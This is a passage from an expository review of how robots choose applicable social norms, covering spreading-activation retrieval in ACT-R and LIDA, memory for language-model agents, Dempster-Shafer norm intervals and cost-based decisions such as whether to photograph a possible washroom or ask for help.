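Suppose a robot enters a bookshop and sees shelves, which are equally common in bookshops and libraries. The shelves should leave the odds between the two even. But they activate the norm of keeping one's voice down, which the robot's network links to libraries four times as strongly as to bookshops. If the robot counts the active norm as evidence, the odds that it is in a library rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. The library guess then activates the norm of leaving used books on the trolley, which has the same ratio, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, although the robot has still seen only shelves.

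The robot wrongly counts its own inferences as observations. It derived the norms from the shelves and the network, so they contain no new information about the room. Malle and colleagues suggest testing the norms that a guess predicts by watching other people or by calculating how likely those norms are in combination with the ones already active. Watching people can reveal a mistake, but the calculation cannot do so by itself, because library norms will always fit well with other library norms.

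Looking for more evidence helps the robot tell a library from a bookshop only if it looks for features that differ between the two, such as a till or price stickers. People reading can be found in both. If the robot looks carefully for a lending desk and finds none, it should count that as evidence against the library. Malle and colleagues do specify that the features should be distinctive of the suspected context, which excludes people reading. But a robot that looks only for signs of a library may never look for a till.

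Other people's behaviour can also mislead the robot. Customers in a half-empty bookshop don't say much, and their silence looks the same as if they were obeying a norm. The robot may even cause the behaviour it takes as confirmation that the norm applies. If it whispers a question to a customer, the customer may well whisper back.

Tan and colleagues faced a similar problem with ownership and found a simple way around it. Their robot predicts owners from what it perceives, and it can also infer owners from rules. If the only rule about throwing things away protects owned objects, and someone forbids the robot to throw away the wallet, then the wallet must have an owner. When Alexis is the only candidate, the formula for updating probabilities raises the robot's estimate from 0.75 to 1:

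P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden) = 1 × 0.75 / 0.75 = 1

The robot learns some of its rules from its own predictions about owners. If it then used those rules to train the predictions, it would be learning from its own guesses and would become overconfident. Tan and colleagues therefore use perception to supply the starting estimate for the inference from rules, but never feed the results of that inference back into the perceptual model or the learning of new rules. In their simulation, ownership accuracy was barely lower with inference from rules (89.7%) than without it (90.4%). The inference did not improve accuracy because the robot received the true owners along with the permissions.

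A robot using the combined method could follow the same principle. It would list what it has perceived separately from what it has inferred, and only what it has perceived could change the probability it assigns to a context. It would still use active norms to decide where to look. In the bookshop, its estimate would stay at 50% until it saw the till.

### Costs and failures compared

| | Context-first | Feature-first | Combined |
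|---|---|---|---|
| Work before deployment | List the contexts and the norms for each | Link each norm to its cues, with all its conditions | Both |
| Work on arrival | Classify the whole situation | Detect many separate features and events | Detect a few features, then look selectively |
| Typical mistake | The wrong set of norms, or half of the right one | A stray norm, or two that conflict | A first guess that the robot never properly tests |

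Context-first selection takes little computation once the robot has labelled its context, because it can keep the same norms until the situation changes. It suits a robot that moves between a small number of known contexts. Malle and colleagues give a nursing home and a cafeteria as examples, where a builder could supply a list of reliable indicators for each context so the robot would not have to examine everything in view. If the robot mislabels the context, however, it selects the whole set of norms for the wrong one.

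With feature-first selection, a mistake usually stays small. A robot that mistakes a red lamp for a balloon may expect a party game, but it will still keep its voice down near the shelves. However, the robot has to keep looking for elderly people, lit candles and everything else that appears in a norm's conditions. The reasoner of Ribino and colleagues goes through its stored norms to find those whose conditions hold. This is quick with three norms, and a computer could check even ten thousand quickly if it had the facts, but gathering those facts is harder.

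The combined method should need less looking than feature-first selection and fewer ready-made entries for unusual occasions than context-first selection. Nobody seems to have tested this by running all three methods on the same robot in the same rooms, and existing systems had too few norms for these differences to show.

For norms that protect people from serious harm or embarrassment, a builder can use both methods. The ban on taking pictures in the washroom could become active if either the place label or a single feature, such as a row of cubicles, indicated a washroom. The two methods would often fail for different reasons, so the robot would be less likely to miss the ban. Jackson and colleagues used a laser scanner because it works in poor light and in all directions, but it also lets the robot recognise the washroom without a camera. A robot that relied on camera images to find the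 cubicles would already be filming in the washroom when the ban became active.

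## Retrieving norms by spreading activation

If single cues are to suggest norms, a robot needs a way to add up the support for each norm and decide when a norm has enough to enter the active set. One candidate comes from a psychological theory of how people recall concepts. *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (Collins and Loftus, 1975) treats memory as a network of linked concepts. When someone reads a word, its concept becomes active and passes activation along its links, more along strong links than weak ones. This would explain semantic priming, as when reading "nurse" speeds up recognition of "doctor".

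Collins and Loftus built on Quillian's work from the 1960s, which was more a plan for giving a computer humanlike knowledge of words than an explanation of data. Quillian's search starts from two or more concepts at once and continues until their activation meets. A search for norms could work the same way. In the library, activation from the bookshelves and from the people reading would meet at the norm of keeping quiet.

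### The ACT-R equations

ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, puts numbers on this idea. Its creator, Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, describes a large store of small units of knowledge, from which activation selects those that suit the present context. A unit that holds a fact is called a chunk, and a builder could store each norm as one. A tutorial, ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), gives the activation of a chunk as

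A = B + Σ WⱼSⱼ + noise

where Σ means "add up over all the cues j".

B is the base-level activation, which is higher for chunks that the agent has used often and recently. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the usual formula:

B = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + … + 1/√tₙ)

Each t is the time since one past use. If a robot counts time in days, a norm it used once, yesterday, has a B of ln(1) = 0. A norm it used one, four and 49 days ago has a B of ln(1 + 1/2 + 1/7), or about 0.5.

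W is the attention that each cue receives. The total is normally 1, and ACT-R divides it equally, so if there are three cues, each gets a third.

S is the strength of the link between a cue and a chunk:

S = Smax − ln(fan)

Smax is a constant, and the fan is the number of items linked to the cue. In ACT-R, this number includes the cue itself, so a cue linked to a single norm has a fan of 2. If there is no link, S is zero.

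The logarithm comes from interpreting the links statistically. According to Brasoveanu, S approximates ln(P(item | cue) / P(item)), which measures how much more likely the agent is to need the item when the cue is present. If a cue points equally to all the items in its fan, P(item | cue) is 1/fan, and the expression becomes −ln P(item) − ln(fan). Smax therefore corresponds to −ln P(item). An Smax of 2 would suit a norm that the agent needs on about 14% of occasions.

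ACT-R retrieves the chunk with the highest activation if that activation reaches a threshold. Retrieval takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where A is the chunk's activation and F is a constant, so ACT-R retrieves more active chunks faster.

### The ringing phone in numbers

Suppose a robot in the library notices bookshelves, people reading and a ringing phone. Smax is 2, total attention is 1 and the threshold is 0.6. The norm "be quiet" has a B of 0, and "answer calls" has a B of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for real norms, and the calculation leaves out the noise term.

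| Cue | Fan | Link strength | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelves | 2 | 2 − ln 2 = 1.31 | Be quiet |
| Readers | 4 | 2 − ln 4 = 0.61 | Be quiet |
| Ringing phone | 6 | 2 − ln 6 = 0.21 | Answer calls |

With three cues, each gets a third of the attention:

- Be quiet: 0 + (1.31 + 0.61)/3 = 0.64
- Answer calls: 0.5 + 0.21/3 = 0.57

Only "be quiet" reaches the threshold. Now suppose that a pillar hides the shelves. The two remaining cues get half of the attention each:

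- Be quiet: 0 + 0.61/2 = 0.31
- Answer calls: 0.5 + 0.21/2 = 0.60

The second figure is 0.604 before rounding, so "answer calls" narrowly passes and "be quiet" drops out. The robot answers the phone in its normal voice, although it hasn't moved and the phone is ringing as before. "Answer calls" gained activation only because the phone is now one of two cues instead of three.

Irrelevant cues have the opposite effect. If the robot sees the shelves again but also counts a potted plant as a cue, each cue gets a quarter of the attention. "Be quiet" falls to 0.48 and "answer calls" to 0.55, and the robot retrieves neither norm. A builder therefore has to decide what counts as a cue before the formula is useful. The results are also sensitive to noise. With a typical amount, "be quiet" would pass the threshold in the original scene only slightly more than half the time.

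The owner of the phone needed both norms, but an ordinary ACT-R request returns one chunk. To get both, a robot would have to repeat the request or accept every norm above the threshold. Both norms would pass if the threshold were lowered to 0.5 in the original scene, or to 0.3 with the shelves hidden.

Base-level activation causes a more serious problem, because some important norms are rarely needed. Suppose the robot has followed the norm of leaving the building during a fire alarm only once, 400 days ago. The norm's B is ln(1/20), or −3.0. Even if the alarm is the only cue and has no other links, it adds just 1.31, and the norm stays far below the threshold. A builder could prevent this by giving a higher starting value to norms that people demand strongly, whatever their history of use.

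Despite these difficulties, spreading activation gives the robot a graded measure, so losing sight of one cue lowers a norm's activation but doesn't necessarily stop the robot from retrieving it. The calculation is also fast if the robot has an index from cues to norms. The three cues in the library link to at most nine norms in total, so the robot only has to update those norms, however many thousands it has stored. The builder has to add this index, because the tutorial's own program compares each request with every sentence in its memory. The builder also has to list separately any norm whose B alone exceeds the threshold, because the robot would retrieve that norm without any cue.

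### Cues with many links

Subtracting the logarithm of the fan makes a distinctive cue count for more than a common one. The reason for this comes from an experiment Anderson published in 1974, which the tutorial uses as its example. People learned 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and were then asked whether they had seen particular sentences before. Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. Recognising a sentence took 1.11 seconds on average when both its person and its place appeared in only one sentence, and 1.36 seconds when both appeared in three, a slowing known as the fan effect.

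ACT-R reproduces the pattern fairly well. For "The lawyer is in the store", where each word appears in one sentence, the activation is 0.91 and retrieval takes 0.25 seconds. For "The hippie is in the bank", where the hippie appears in three sentences and the bank in two, activation drops to 0.36 and retrieval takes 0.44 seconds. After the modellers adjusted two constants to fit the data, the model's times differed from people's by about 0.05 seconds on average across all conditions.

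Real cues have far more than three links. Typical experiments have used fans of one to four, and in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues calculated what the model predicts for larger ones. With the tutorial's constants, accuracy on studied sentences falls from 100% to 50% as soon as each word appears in four sentences, because activation drops below the threshold and the model starts guessing. Adding noise makes the fall gradual, but accuracy can then sink below the guessing rate for a while, since one of the many competing chunks is often retrieved instead.

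People seem to cope much better than this with subjects they know a lot about. The prediction is hard to check because people would have to memorise so many sentences. Fisher and colleagues estimate that the study phase alone would take 11 to 33 hours for a fan of 100.

A norm network would reach such fans immediately. With an Smax of 2, a cue linked to seven norms has a strength of 2 − ln 8, which is slightly below zero, so noticing the cue would make those norms harder to retrieve. A human being is a cue for hundreds of norms. Fisher and colleagues report that the ACT-R software sets negative spreading to zero by default, which keeps the cue from hindering retrieval but also keeps it from helping. Smax would have to exceed 4.6 for a cue linked to 100 norms to help.

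It is unclear which memories count towards a concept's fan. Kwok, West and Kelly raised this question in *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, after modelling three experiments with more complex material. A robot may know two hundred facts about phones, from battery life to the price of a new screen. If all of them count, a ringing phone will hardly activate any norm.

### Association and applicability

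Activation measures how strongly the present cues are associated with a norm. Whether the norm applies is a different matter.

A norm applies only if all its conditions hold, but activation is a sum, so a strong cue can make up for a missing one. Suppose the robot walks into a bookshop and notices only the shelves. They get all of its attention, and "be quiet" reaches an activation of 1.31, twice its value in the library. A builder who read activation as the probability that a norm applies would conclude that silence is more likely to be required in the bookshop than in the library.

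A norm can also mention a cue as an exception. "Visitors may make phone calls, except in the library" is linked to libraries, so the library cue helps activate this permission in the one place where it doesn't apply.

Malle and colleagues' example of a table and chair shows how association can favour the wrong norm. Suppose that each link in a network passes on a fixed share of activation. The table node passes 0.6 of its activation directly to "eat here". It also passes 0.8 to the chair node, which passes 0.8 of that to "sit here". "Sit here" therefore receives 0.64, more than "eat here", so a robot that followed the most active norm would sit on the table.

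ACT-R avoids this mistake because its activation spreads only one step, from a cue to the chunks that contain it. But tables and chairs usually stand together, and when both are in view, both norms become active. Their activation doesn't indicate which action belongs to which object, so each norm has to store that pairing, and the robot has to follow it when it plans.

### Inhibition, separate links and a later check

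Inhibition, in which an active item lowers the activation of others, can suppress a misleading association. For example, a sign saying "Talking allowed on this floor" could have an inhibitory link to "be quiet". This works for exceptions that somebody has foreseen, but each one needs another link. Letting norms inhibit each other in general is riskier. In the library, "be quiet" would lower the activation of "answer calls", although the phone's owner has to satisfy both.

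People seem to inhibit associations more slowly than they activate them. In one word-recognition experiment, people learned to expect parts of a building after the word "body". They still recognised "heart" faster than normal a quarter of a second after seeing "body", but more slowly than normal after two seconds. If the same is true of norms, a robot modelled on people should wait a moment before acting on the first norms it retrieves.

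The robot could also keep links between cues and norms separate from links between words. It would set the strength of each cue-norm link by how often the norm applied when the cue was present, as Brasoveanu's formula requires if "needing" an item means that the norm applies. Only these links would count towards a cue's fan, so facts about phone batteries would no longer matter. Malle and colleagues suggest that people may see norms in objects and places somewhat as they see possible uses in them, which would also require a special kind of link. With separate links, activation would no longer spread from the table through the chair, but the robot would still add up cues that should be required together.

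To decide whether a retrieved norm applies, a robot needs to check the norm's conditions. ACT-R's account of the fan effect includes a similar check. When the model is given "A hippie is in the cave", a sentence nobody studied, it may retrieve "A hippie is in the park" because both mention the hippie. It then compares the places and rejects the sentence because they differ. A robot could likewise treat "be quiet" as a suggestion and check it by looking for a lending desk or a till.

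Checking three retrieved norms takes much less computation than checking ten thousand. The check also allows a lower threshold, since it will remove many of the extra norms. But it cannot restore a norm that the robot never retrieved. For example, with the shelves hidden and the threshold at 0.6, the robot would confirm that a phone is ringing and answer it loudly.

### Activation in moral and social agents

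The most detailed proposal for retrieving moral rules by association uses LIDA, a general model of human thinking. In LIDA, features, objects, feelings and actions are nodes in a network with excitatory and inhibitory links. Five to ten times a second, the nodes whose activation exceeds a threshold form a picture of the current situation, which then cues memories. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) describes an employee tempted to copy the company's expensive photo software onto a home computer. The idea of copying is associated with stealing, so it brings up the rule "thou shalt not steal", and a small process called an objector uses the rule to oppose the idea.

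A timer limits the debate. An objection stops and resets the timer, a supporting argument restarts it, and the agent acts on a proposal that survives until time runs out. Each restart allows less time, and arguments lose activation each time they come to mind, so the debate doesn't go on for ever. A rule that comes up often in similar situations, such as "don't copy software without a licence", can become a node of its own and inhibit conflicting proposals before any debate starts.

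Spreading activation fits the evidence that people recall a prohibition when they consider the forbidden action. But the agent recalls the rule against stealing only if it already associates copying with stealing. The rule can also come to mind when it doesn't apply, since some licences allow a second copy at home. The debate between temptation and objection may reveal this, but a strong temptation can also outlast a weak objection, whether or not the licence allows the copy.

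Wallach and colleagues did not build the agent they describe. Parts of LIDA were running at the time, and its predecessor, IDA, found new postings for US sailors, but no version made moral decisions of this kind. A later LIDA agent ran in a simulation. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews nine systems, describes how the agent decides whether to finish feeding one patient when it hears an urgent or non-urgent call. The agent follows simple constraints, and Hajdas found no evaluation of it beyond the simulation.

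Work with ACT-R comes closer to testing spreading activation with real users. Augello and colleagues used it for an animated storyteller that tries to persuade people to follow rules such as wearing a mask. They chose ACT-R partly because spreading activation could retrieve the rules for the dialogue. When a user reports an allergy, the storyteller stops insisting on the mask. In a study with 64 participants, users became more inclined to reconsider their beliefs. The researchers asked how ethical, persuasive and engaging the storyteller seemed, so the results don't show how often activation retrieved the right rule.

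Hajdas also covers a home robot based on Soar, another general model of thinking. The robot receives health data about family members and obeys, partly obeys or refuses their requests for food, for instance by suggesting something else to eat. It chooses the action with the highest utility score. This is a moral decision of sorts, but the robot doesn't activate norms to make it.

EMIL-A, a design for simulated agents by Conte, Andrighetto and colleagues, gives each norm a salience that changes with what the agent observes. Salience rises when others comply or punish violations, and falls when violations go unpunished. Salience is more like B than like the links to cues, because it reflects how much a norm currently matters in the group, regardless of which cues are present. This would help with the fire alarm, since a norm could stay salient because other people insist on it, even if the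 agent had hardly ever used it. The researchers tested these agents in simulated societies, mainly to study how norms spread and last, and not on robots that have to recognise a setting such as a library.

The nine systems in Hajdas's review each use a different architecture, and they share no benchmark. Nobody appears to have measured how often spreading activation gives a robot the right norms for a scene, or compared it with a plain list of norms for each place.

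### Memory for language-model agents

Most recent work on spreading activation concerns agents built on language models. These agents keep records outside the model and must choose which to put into the prompt. They usually select records whose text resembles the current request. This can miss a useful norm, because "take calls in the foyer" may not closely resemble a description of a reading room.

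*SYNAPSE* (2026) starts from records that share names or meaning with the request and spreads activation from them through a graph of events and concepts. It weakens the influence of records with many links, as ACT-R does. Strongly active records also suppress weaker competitors, a process called lateral inhibition. According to a later paper, *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026), SYNAPSE improved recall for questions about time and questions that require several linked facts.

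*HeLa-Mem* (2026) treats associations more cautiously. It first selects the records that score best by similarity, shared keywords and age, then adds a few others that score well only because of their links to active records. A norm retriever could copy this by reserving some places in the active set for norms that cues support directly, so that a chain of associations could never push them out.

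These systems differ in where their links come from. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) criticises the classic theory for having no way to learn links from experience, and trains a neural network to link things that occur together in time. Using this method for social norms would bring back the problem with ice cream at the beach, so a robot would have to learn its links from corrections and complaints as well as from what it sees.

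*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval* proposes to decide which records the agent is authorised to use before scoring any of them. It also lets a retrieved record supply new cues for the next round of retrieval. The first idea would suit norms well, because a robot visiting a library could exclude the librarian's duties before activation spread to them. The second would need care, because a norm retrieved by mistake could lead the robot to retrieve others like it.

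More generally, *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, warns that retrieving too little makes an agent forgetful and inconsistent, while retrieving too much adds noise and cost. It treats retrieved memories as candidates that must pass another selection step before the model uses them. A robot could check at that step whether a retrieved norm applies.

A builder with a few dozen norms could skip retrieval and put them all into the prompt, leaving the language model to pick out the relevant ones. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) uses ACT-R's equation to design tests of how models recall facts from their prompts, but doesn't assume that the models have anything like ACT-R's activation.

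The systems described here store conversations, events and facts, and none has been tested on social norms. The field is also young. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published in March, two months after SYNAPSE, still lists spreading activation among the ideas that could improve retrieval.

Using such a memory for norms would also make robots harder to test. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which links grow stronger or weaker with experience, so the same request can retrieve different records at different times. This helps an assistant keep up with a changing project, but two robots that started with identical norms could behave differently in the same library a year later. An engineer would need a record of their link strengths to find out why.

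## Choosing norms when the context is uncertain

To check whether a retrieved norm applies, a robot has to identify what kind of place it is in, which is sometimes unclear. In the doorway between a library and a boardroom, for example, it has good evidence for both. The norm can also be uncertain even when the place is clear. In the recognition experiment, 42% of the people who judged the library picture said that talking was permitted there, although the picture clearly showed a library.

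Uncertainty about the context and uncertainty about the norm need different remedies. A robot can learn from a sign over the door that it is in a library, but not whether visitors may talk. Watching readers for a week would teach the robot a lot about talking in libraries, but wouldn't help it recognize a library from the doorway.

A robot cannot remove all uncertainty about norms by collecting more evidence, because people disagree about them. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) reports an experiment with short written scenes that stated the context. In one scene, a robot is helping someone cook and detects seven objects when the person says "hand me the spatula", and the relevant norm is to cook with clean tools. For one of the norms in the experiment, 59% of 145 votes matched the norm, 33% matched it partly and 8% did not match. The researchers kept only questions for which the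 norm's answer was the most popular, so people probably disagree more in general.

### Belief, plausibility and the uncertainty interval

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A robot that has never seen anyone in a library might estimate a 50% chance that talking is permitted. Another that has watched 500 visitors, half of whom talked, might give the same estimate. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining uncertain evidence, distinguishes these robots by letting each leave some of its belief uncommitted, with the first leaving more than the second.

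The robot lists a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, such as "permitted" and "not permitted". It then divides a total weight of 1 among them, but it may also give weight to several possibilities together without choosing between them. Suppose it gives 0.3 to "permitted", 0.4 to "not permitted" and 0.3 to "one or the other". The theory defines two numbers for any claim A:

- Belief: Bel(A) = the sum of all weights that support A outright
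- Plausibility: Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

The belief that talking is permitted is 0.3, and its plausibility is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Together they form the uncertainty interval [0.3, 0.6]. The robot that has seen nobody has the interval [0, 1], while the one that has watched 500 visitors has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5].

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach an interval to every norm. In their example, the ban on yelling in a library has the interval [0.9, 1] and the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6]. They interpret the centre of the interval as how far the norm holds, and a narrower interval as a sign of more evidence.

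### Learning the interval from people's answers

Their algorithm learns the intervals for one norm frame at a time, such as all the permissions for a library. It uses the yes-or-no answers participants gave in the recognition experiment as evidence.

1. Start every norm at [0, 1].
2. Take one person's answers and calculate the belief and plausibility that they alone would justify for each norm. A yes makes both numbers 1, and a no makes both 0. A missing answer makes belief 0 and plausibility 1.
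3. Mix these numbers with the old ones: new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief from the answers. Do the same for plausibility. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1.
4. Go on to the next person.

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, three answers change the interval like this:

| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| No | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
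| Yes | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Each answer, yes or no, shrinks the width to 90% of its previous value. The width therefore depends on how many answers the algorithm has processed, not on whether people agree. A larger p₂ makes the robot learn faster but forget faster, because each new answer reduces the influence of earlier ones. This is useful where norms change, but less so when the latest answer is unreliable.

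In a companion paper, Sarathy and colleagues ran the algorithm on 30 people's judgements of a library and a jogging path. The intervals narrowed around the actual share of people who said yes, separately for each place, even for actions such as running that appeared in both. The results were very similar when the algorithm processed the same answers many times in random order.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) uses the same kind of interval for norms that people state in words, such as a norm about eating on a bus, with one interval for how people evaluate the action and another for how common it is. It merges statements with Dempster's rule, the theory's original method of combining evidence, which strengthens belief when sources agree. If two people each support a ban with a weight of 0.6 and leave 0.4 uncommitted, the combined belief is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The rule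 is valid only if the sources are independent, so the robot becomes too confident if both people are repeating what the same teacher told them.

### From the library into the boardroom

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle also simulated two agents that walk from a library into a boardroom and learn permissions on the way. One agent always knows which context it is in. The other is unsure only around the threshold, where it counts what it observes towards both contexts. The table gives some of the intervals they learned by the end, next to the share of people in the experiment who said yes.

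| Permission | People who said yes | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Using computers in the library | 0.95 | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |

For talking in the library, the unsure agent's interval is narrower than the sure agent's but does not contain the true value of 0.42. An engineer who took a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong agent. Across the ten permissions with data, all of the sure agent's intervals contained the true value, but only four of the unsure agent's did, although some of the misses were small.

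Sarathy and colleagues explain that the unsure agent mixed evidence from the two rooms. Everyone accepted talking in the boardroom, so answers about the boardroom raised the agent's estimate for the library. They also narrowed the interval, because the algorithm treats every additional answer as more evidence, even if it is about the wrong room. The published numbers fit this explanation closely. If boardroom answers receive 40% of the weight in the library's record, the sure agent's interval becomes

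0.6 × [0.27, 0.64] + 0.4 × [1, 1] = [0.56, 0.78]

which is almost exactly what the unsure agent learned.

The researchers expected the interval to narrow, but they also expected an agent that was less sure of its context to be less certain of its norms. For talking, the interval was instead narrower when the agent was less sure of its context, because the interval represents only uncertainty about the norm. The agent cannot record that an answer may belong to another room.

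The result for computers suggests that an agent could avoid this problem by discounting observations made when it is unsure of its context. There were no answers about using computers in the boardroom, so the unsure agent apparently treated its observations there as missing answers. This widened the library interval, which still contained the true value. If the agent had also treated the boardroom answers about talking as missing, its library interval would have been about [0.16, 0.78], which is vague but correct. The learning format already gives each observation a reliability weight, which can reflect how sure the agent was of its context.

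The simulation shows how the error arises, but not how often a real robot would make it. The researchers set in advance how sure each agent was at every point of the walk, and neither agent had to recognise a room.

### Six ways to decide

A robot can't choose an action from an interval or a probability alone. Suppose someone orders a robot to photograph a room that its place recognition system rates as 10% likely to be a washroom. The penalties, invented for this example, are 100 for photographing a washroom, 5 for refusing needlessly in any other room, and 1 for asking. Asking is assumed to produce a correct answer.

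| Rule | What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest context | Photographs | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Average the norms over contexts | Photographs, because permission averages 0.9 | 10 |
| Obey the norms of every plausible context | Refuses | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Minimise expected cost, with nobody to ask | Refuses | 4.5 |
| Ask | Asks, then follows the answer | 1 |
| Look again | Scans the room a second time | Depends on the scan |

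If p is the probability that the room is a washroom and the robot cannot ask, photographing has a lower expected loss than refusing only when 100p < 5(1 − p), or p is below about 4.8%. If the robot can ask, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1% and 80%. The robot should take the photograph below that range and refuse above it. A robot that acts on the most likely context ignores these losses and would photograph the room even if the probability of a washroom were 49%.

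Averaging norms can produce a value that is true in no real context. If a robot is 60% sure that it is in the library and 40% sure that it is in the boardroom, its average for "talking is permitted" is

0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.65

But the true value is 0.42 in the library and 1.0 in the boardroom. A robot that acted on 0.65 might lower its voice slightly, which would disturb the readers in the library and make it hard to hear in the meeting. The unsure agent made a similar mistake in its memory of past observations. Averaging costs avoids this problem because the robot still considers what a given action would do in each room.

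Whether a second scan is worthwhile depends on what the robot could do afterwards. Suppose the scan adds a loss of 0.2, detects 90% of washrooms and mistakes 5% of other rooms for washrooms. If there is nobody to ask, scanning and acting on the result has an expected loss of about 1.4, compared with 4.5 for refusing outright. If there is somebody to ask, the scan is not worthwhile, because even when it finds no sign of a washroom, the chance of one is still about 1.2%, high enough that the robot should ask anyway. A scan that detected 99% of washrooms would be worthwhile, since the robot could then usually take the photograph without asking. These figures assume that the scan's errors are independent of the robot's earlier ones, which is unlikely if the robot looks from the same spot with the same sensor.

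Sometimes the robot can only estimate the chance of a washroom as a range, say 2% to 20%. The expected loss is then between 2 and 20 for photographing and between 4 and 4.9 for refusing. A pessimistic robot compares the worst cases and refuses, while an optimistic one compares the best cases and takes the photograph. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews rules for such cases and applies five of them to a choice of stocks when nothing is known about the future economy, which leads to four different choices.

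One of these rules, which treats all scenarios as equally likely, can give different results depending on how the scenarios are divided. Denœux shows that the preferred stock can change if someone splits one scenario into two according to whether there is life on Mars. Similarly, a robot using this rule would give a washroom a 50% chance if its list of rooms were "washroom" and "other", but only 25% if the builder had divided "other" into corridor, lab and study room.

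The Hurwicz rule avoids this by considering only the best and worst outcomes of each option, weighted by a degree of pessimism between 0 and 1 that the builder still has to choose. In the washroom case, the robot would take the photograph only if its pessimism were below about 0.12. When the robot can ask at a loss of 1, however, asking has the lowest loss across the whole interval.

### Where the costs come from

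Only the ratios between the penalties affect the decision, so a builder could ask people how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one photograph in a washroom. An answer of 20 would fit penalties of 100 for the photograph and 5 for a needless refusal. Ratings of norm strength help less, because they show that one violation is worse than another but not how many times worse.

The costs also change with the situation. If the robot is checking for people left behind after a fire alarm, the cost of a refusal might be 50 instead of 5, and photographing would be better than refusing as long as the chance of a washroom was below a third. The costs also fall on different people, since a refusal affects the person who gave the order and a photograph harms somebody else. A robot that learned its costs from its owner's complaints would hear mostly about refusals, and could become too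 willing to take pictures.

Criado, Argente and colleagues (2014), in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, combine importance and uncertainty in one number. Their example is a firefighter who must abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky. Three experts rate the importance of this norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to experts who disagree with the rest, and arrives at 0.64. It is 50% sure that the rescue is risky and completely sure that it is acting as a firefighter, so the norm's relevance is

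0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

The agent then compares the likely consequences of obeying and disobeying. A norm's relevance is its importance multiplied by the probability that it applies. This resembles an expected loss, but importance cannot exceed 1. A washroom ban with an importance of 1 and a 10% chance of applying would get a relevance of 0.1, the same as a minor norm with an importance of 0.2 and a 50% chance. To give the ban a higher relevance, the builder would have to rate the importance of ordinary norms very close to zero.

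Criado and colleagues tested the design in thousands of simulated rescues and scored each version of the firefighter by multiplying the victims' survival rate by the firefighter's. A firefighter that ignored the norm scored 22%, and one that left whenever the surrounding fire passed a fixed limit scored 63%. The new design scored 67% if the agent valued both kinds of life equally, but only 36% if it valued its own life half as much as the victims'. The agent's values made far more difference than the more flexible reasoning. The firefighter could always tell which neighbouring squares were burning, so the simulation did not test faulty perception.

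### When caution conflicts with duty

Obeying the norms of every plausible context works well for prohibitions, because a robot can refrain from many things at once. A robot that isn't sure whether it is in a washroom or a library can avoid both taking pictures and making noise. Prescriptions are harder to combine. A robot entering a restaurant may not know whether guests must wait to be seated or order at the counter, and it cannot do both.

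Doing nothing is sometimes the riskier choice. Suppose a robot finds someone lying on the floor of a dim room. The person is probably resting after an exercise class, and the robot should then be quiet. But there is a 5% chance that the person has collapsed and the robot should call for help. If a needless call does 10 units of harm and a missed emergency does 1000, the expected harm is 9.5 for calling and 50 for staying quiet. The robot should therefore call, even though this probably breaks the norm of the room.

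A fixed order of priority among norms would settle some of these conflicts in advance, but in a paper on inconsistent norms, Criado argues that it may be impossible to find one order that works in every situation when the environment changes. Criado proposes letting the agent work out an order for its current circumstances by considering how well different subsets of the norms cohere with each other and with its other beliefs and desires. In the case of the person on the floor, the robot also has the easier option of quietly asking whether they are all right.

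### Robots that know when to ask

A robot that asks for help needs a way to detect when its confidence is too low. Recent designs often follow KnowNo, a planner that Ren and colleagues published in 2023. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that KnowNo produces a set of actions that may be right. The robot carries out the action if there is only one and asks for help if there are several. KnowNo builds the set with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

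Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, applied the method to a robot arm that puts a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. They collected 80 situations, half of them with ambiguous instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", and marked the correct options in each. For each situation, they found the correct option in which the model had the least confidence and calculated how far that confidence fell short of 100%. To include the correct options at least 85% of the time, the method uses the 69th smallest of the 80 shortfalls as its cutoff.

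If that cutoff is 70 percentage points, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 30% confidence. If one option remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks for help. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm by remote control.

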